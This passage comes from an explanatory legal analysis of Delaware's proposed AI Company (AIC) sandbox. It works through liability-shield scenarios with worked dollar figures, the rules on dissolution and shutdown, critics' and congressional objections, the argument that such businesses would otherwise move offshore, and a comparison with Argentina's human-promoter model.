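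If a court accepts that the AIC was adequately capitalised at the time, the AIC pays its $40,000 and the shield seems to protect the trading company's $60,000. But the AIC now owes $1 million, so it needs assets of more than $1,025,000 to be adequately capitalised again. Read literally, the duty to add capital would require the trading company to contribute about $985,000, and the firm could enforce that duty and take the $60,000.

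Section 81-303 conflicts with this duty, because it protects the member from paying the AIC's debts "by way of contribution or otherwise". A court would have to choose between the two provisions. The court might limit the duty to the capital the AIC needed before the accident, because otherwise section 81-303 would protect almost nobody. But the draft contains no such limit, and it expressly gives creditors the right to enforce the duty.

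Suppose the AIC held only $15,000 when the accident happened and the trading company had kept $85,000. The AIC was $10,000 short of the minimum, and the trading company clearly owes that amount. It also loses the extra protection that depends on adequate capital. To hold the trading company liable for the rest, the firm still has to prove that the AIC was merely its instrument or that agency law makes it responsible.

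| Who bears the loss | AIC adequately capitalised, with $40,000 | AIC not adequately capitalised, with $15,000 |
|---|---|---|
| AIC | $40,000 | $15,000 |
| Trading company, if the duty to add capital excludes the accident | Nothing | $10,000, or $85,000 if the firm proves instrumentality or agency |
| Trading company, if the duty covers the accident | $60,000 | $85,000 |
| Trading company's human owner | Nothing | Nothing |
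| Victim | $900,000 to $960,000 | $900,000 to $975,000 |

The firm never collects more than the $100,000 it could have collected from the trading company if there were no AIC. The human owner's savings are safe because the owner is only a shareholder of the member.

The firm could also dispute the first column's premise by arguing that the trading company fails one of the five tests, which requires sufficient capital for the business. $40,000 looks insufficient for software that might cause a $1 million loss. If a court agreed, the company would lose the extra protection even though it had met the Secretary of State's minimum.

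The committee could reduce the problem by making insurance a condition of admission, which the draft allows but does not require. The Secretary of State could also set a high minimum, such as $250,000, the level at which the precaution becomes worth buying under strict liability.

### Shutdown and dissolution

The Secretary of State can immediately suspend a company's test and order its AIC dissolved if there are reasonable grounds to believe, for example, that it is breaking the law or harming the state's residents. The company can appeal to the committee but has no general right to go to court. A creditor, the Secretary of State or the Attorney General can also ask Delaware's Court of Chancery, which specialises in company disputes, to dissolve an AIC. Grounds include inadequate capital, unlawful activity and going 30 days without an AI agent.

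Under section 81-601, an AIC also dissolves when it has no member, so Bayern's company without members could not survive as an AIC. A company stops being a member if it dissolves or goes bankrupt, and an individual stops being one at death. But the rule does not cover the death of the trading company's owner. Only entities can join the sandbox, and the trading company outlives its owner, so the AIC would still have a member, but nobody would be in charge of that member.

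Dissolving an AIC also does not switch off its software. The AIC can go on trading for a reasonable time to get the best price for its assets. If it has no member, the last member's legal representative "may" wind it up but does not have to, and the court can appoint a receiver instead. So in an emergency, the applicant's sworn promise that it can terminate the AI agent matters more than the legal grounds for dissolution.

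### Doubts about the shield

Critics disagree about whether the shield is too weak or too strong. Jenkins (2026), in *Alternative Entities*, reports that Ann Lipton, a corporate law professor, questions whether an AIC would protect its member as intended. The draft gives some grounds for doubt. Besides the duty to add capital, it counts a violation as "willful" even if the violator only should have known that the law prohibited the conduct. An AIC is presumed to know whatever its model can derive, which probably includes a good deal of law. If its AI agent broke a law, a claimant could argue that the member had used the AIC for a willful violation. A careful member would reply that it had not "used" the AIC to do anything illegal.

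Andrew Baker, a law professor at Berkeley, considers the shield too generous and poorly justified, according to TechSpot's *Congress is questioning Delaware's plan to let AI agents run companies* (2026). Jenkins asks why anyone would want to protect the owners of Skynet, the murderous AI system in the *Terminator* films. Both criticisms could be right about different victims. If a court read the duty to add capital broadly, the shield would have little effect against creditors, but if it read the duty narrowly, a stranger could recover only whatever the AIC held.

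James Comer, the Republican chairman of the House Oversight Committee, wrote to Delaware's governor on 26 October to ask for safety assessments and details of industry's involvement. He warned that the inquiry could lead to federal legislation restricting what states do with AI.

The main public case for the AIC is an article by Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez (2026), in *Delaware proposes testing the AIC, a new legal entity for agents*. Charuni Patibanda-Sanchez is Delaware's Secretary of State, who would chair the committee, run the sandbox and set the minimum capital. John Nay is chief executive of Norm Ai, which sells AI compliance software and leads the partnership developing the framework. The Next Web's *Delaware wants to give AI agents their own legal identity* criticises this overlap. The state would also collect $1,000 a year in tax from each AIC, and Patibanda-Sanchez told a June meeting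 that a new type of company would be "a huge benefit to our state's revenues".

### The argument that AI companies would move offshore

Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez reply that autonomous commerce is already possible. If the United States gives it no way to operate accountably, they argue, it will move offshore and onto anonymous infrastructure that no court can reach. In Delaware, they say, officials could monitor it, require capital and shut it down. Patrick Callahan, who chairs the subcommittee behind the draft, adds that AI agents already make transactions with no clear party accountable when things go wrong. In a quote published by Spotlight Delaware, he cites Morgan Stanley, which he says already gives AI agents access to stock trading platforms.

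Morgan Stanley is a poor example of missing accountability, because a customer harmed by its software would know whom to sue. The offshore argument is stronger for companies that want to run an AI-managed business openly, because an official register and a known owner would help them persuade banks, landlords and suppliers to deal with them. The argument is weaker for those who want to avoid the courts, since the sandbox is voluntary and requires records, capital and a named member.

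The argument also supports the sandbox's supervision more than its liability shield. Zeberkiewicz described the shield as the incentive to take part, but an ordinary Delaware limited liability company already protects its owners and can use an AI agent to buy paper. The state needs to offer more only if that protection isn't enough to keep such businesses in Delaware. In that case, officials should be able to name the businesses that need more and explain why strangers should bear part of their risk.

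Patibanda-Sanchez hopes to write the AIC into permanent law if the sandbox test goes well. Until then, the committee can refuse an owner who wants to split one business among ten AICs. Without the committee, the main obstacles would be the annual tax and the minimum capital.

### Argentina's responsible human

Argentina began with a bolder bill, which Federico Sturzenegger, the deregulation minister, defended against Harari's warning about corporate personhood for AI. In August 2026 the government conceded that a human must be responsible for an automated company. Stanciuc describes the plan as requiring a human promoter with unlimited liability.

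This concession addresses only part of Harari's warning. A responsible human gives victims someone to sue and courts someone to punish, but the software can still open accounts, sign contracts and hire people through the company.

The victim of a large accident could collect much more under the Argentine bill than under the Delaware draft. Suppose the trading company were an Argentine automated company with $100,000, and its owner, who has $150,000 in savings, were the promoter. The firm whose ordering system crashed could collect $250,000. Under the Delaware draft it could collect at most $100,000, because no human is answerable for the member.

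| | Delaware's draft of June 2026 | Argentina's plan with a human promoter |
|---|---|---|
| Who stands behind the company | One Delaware company or other entity | A human |
| Who pays when the company's assets run out | The member, if its duty to add capital covers the loss or an exception applies | The promoter, without limit |
| What the victim of the $1 million loss can collect | $40,000 to $100,000 if the AIC was adequately capitalised | $250,000 |

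Unlimited liability makes a minimum capital rule less important when the promoter is rich. But if the promoter is a poor stranger who was paid to sign, the victim needs the company itself to hold capital or insurance. Delaware's approach works better in that case, provided the Secretary of State sets a substantial minimum.

Delaware's rules on records and shutdown would also still be needed if a promoter were liable. The promoter has good reason to stop an AI agent that is causing damage, but may not notice in time or know how. Unlimited liability gives the promoter a stronger reason to keep sparse records, unless the law requires full ones. A law could combine the two approaches by making a human liable for whatever the company cannot pay, and requiring the company to hold capital, record what its software does and prove that someone can turn it off.
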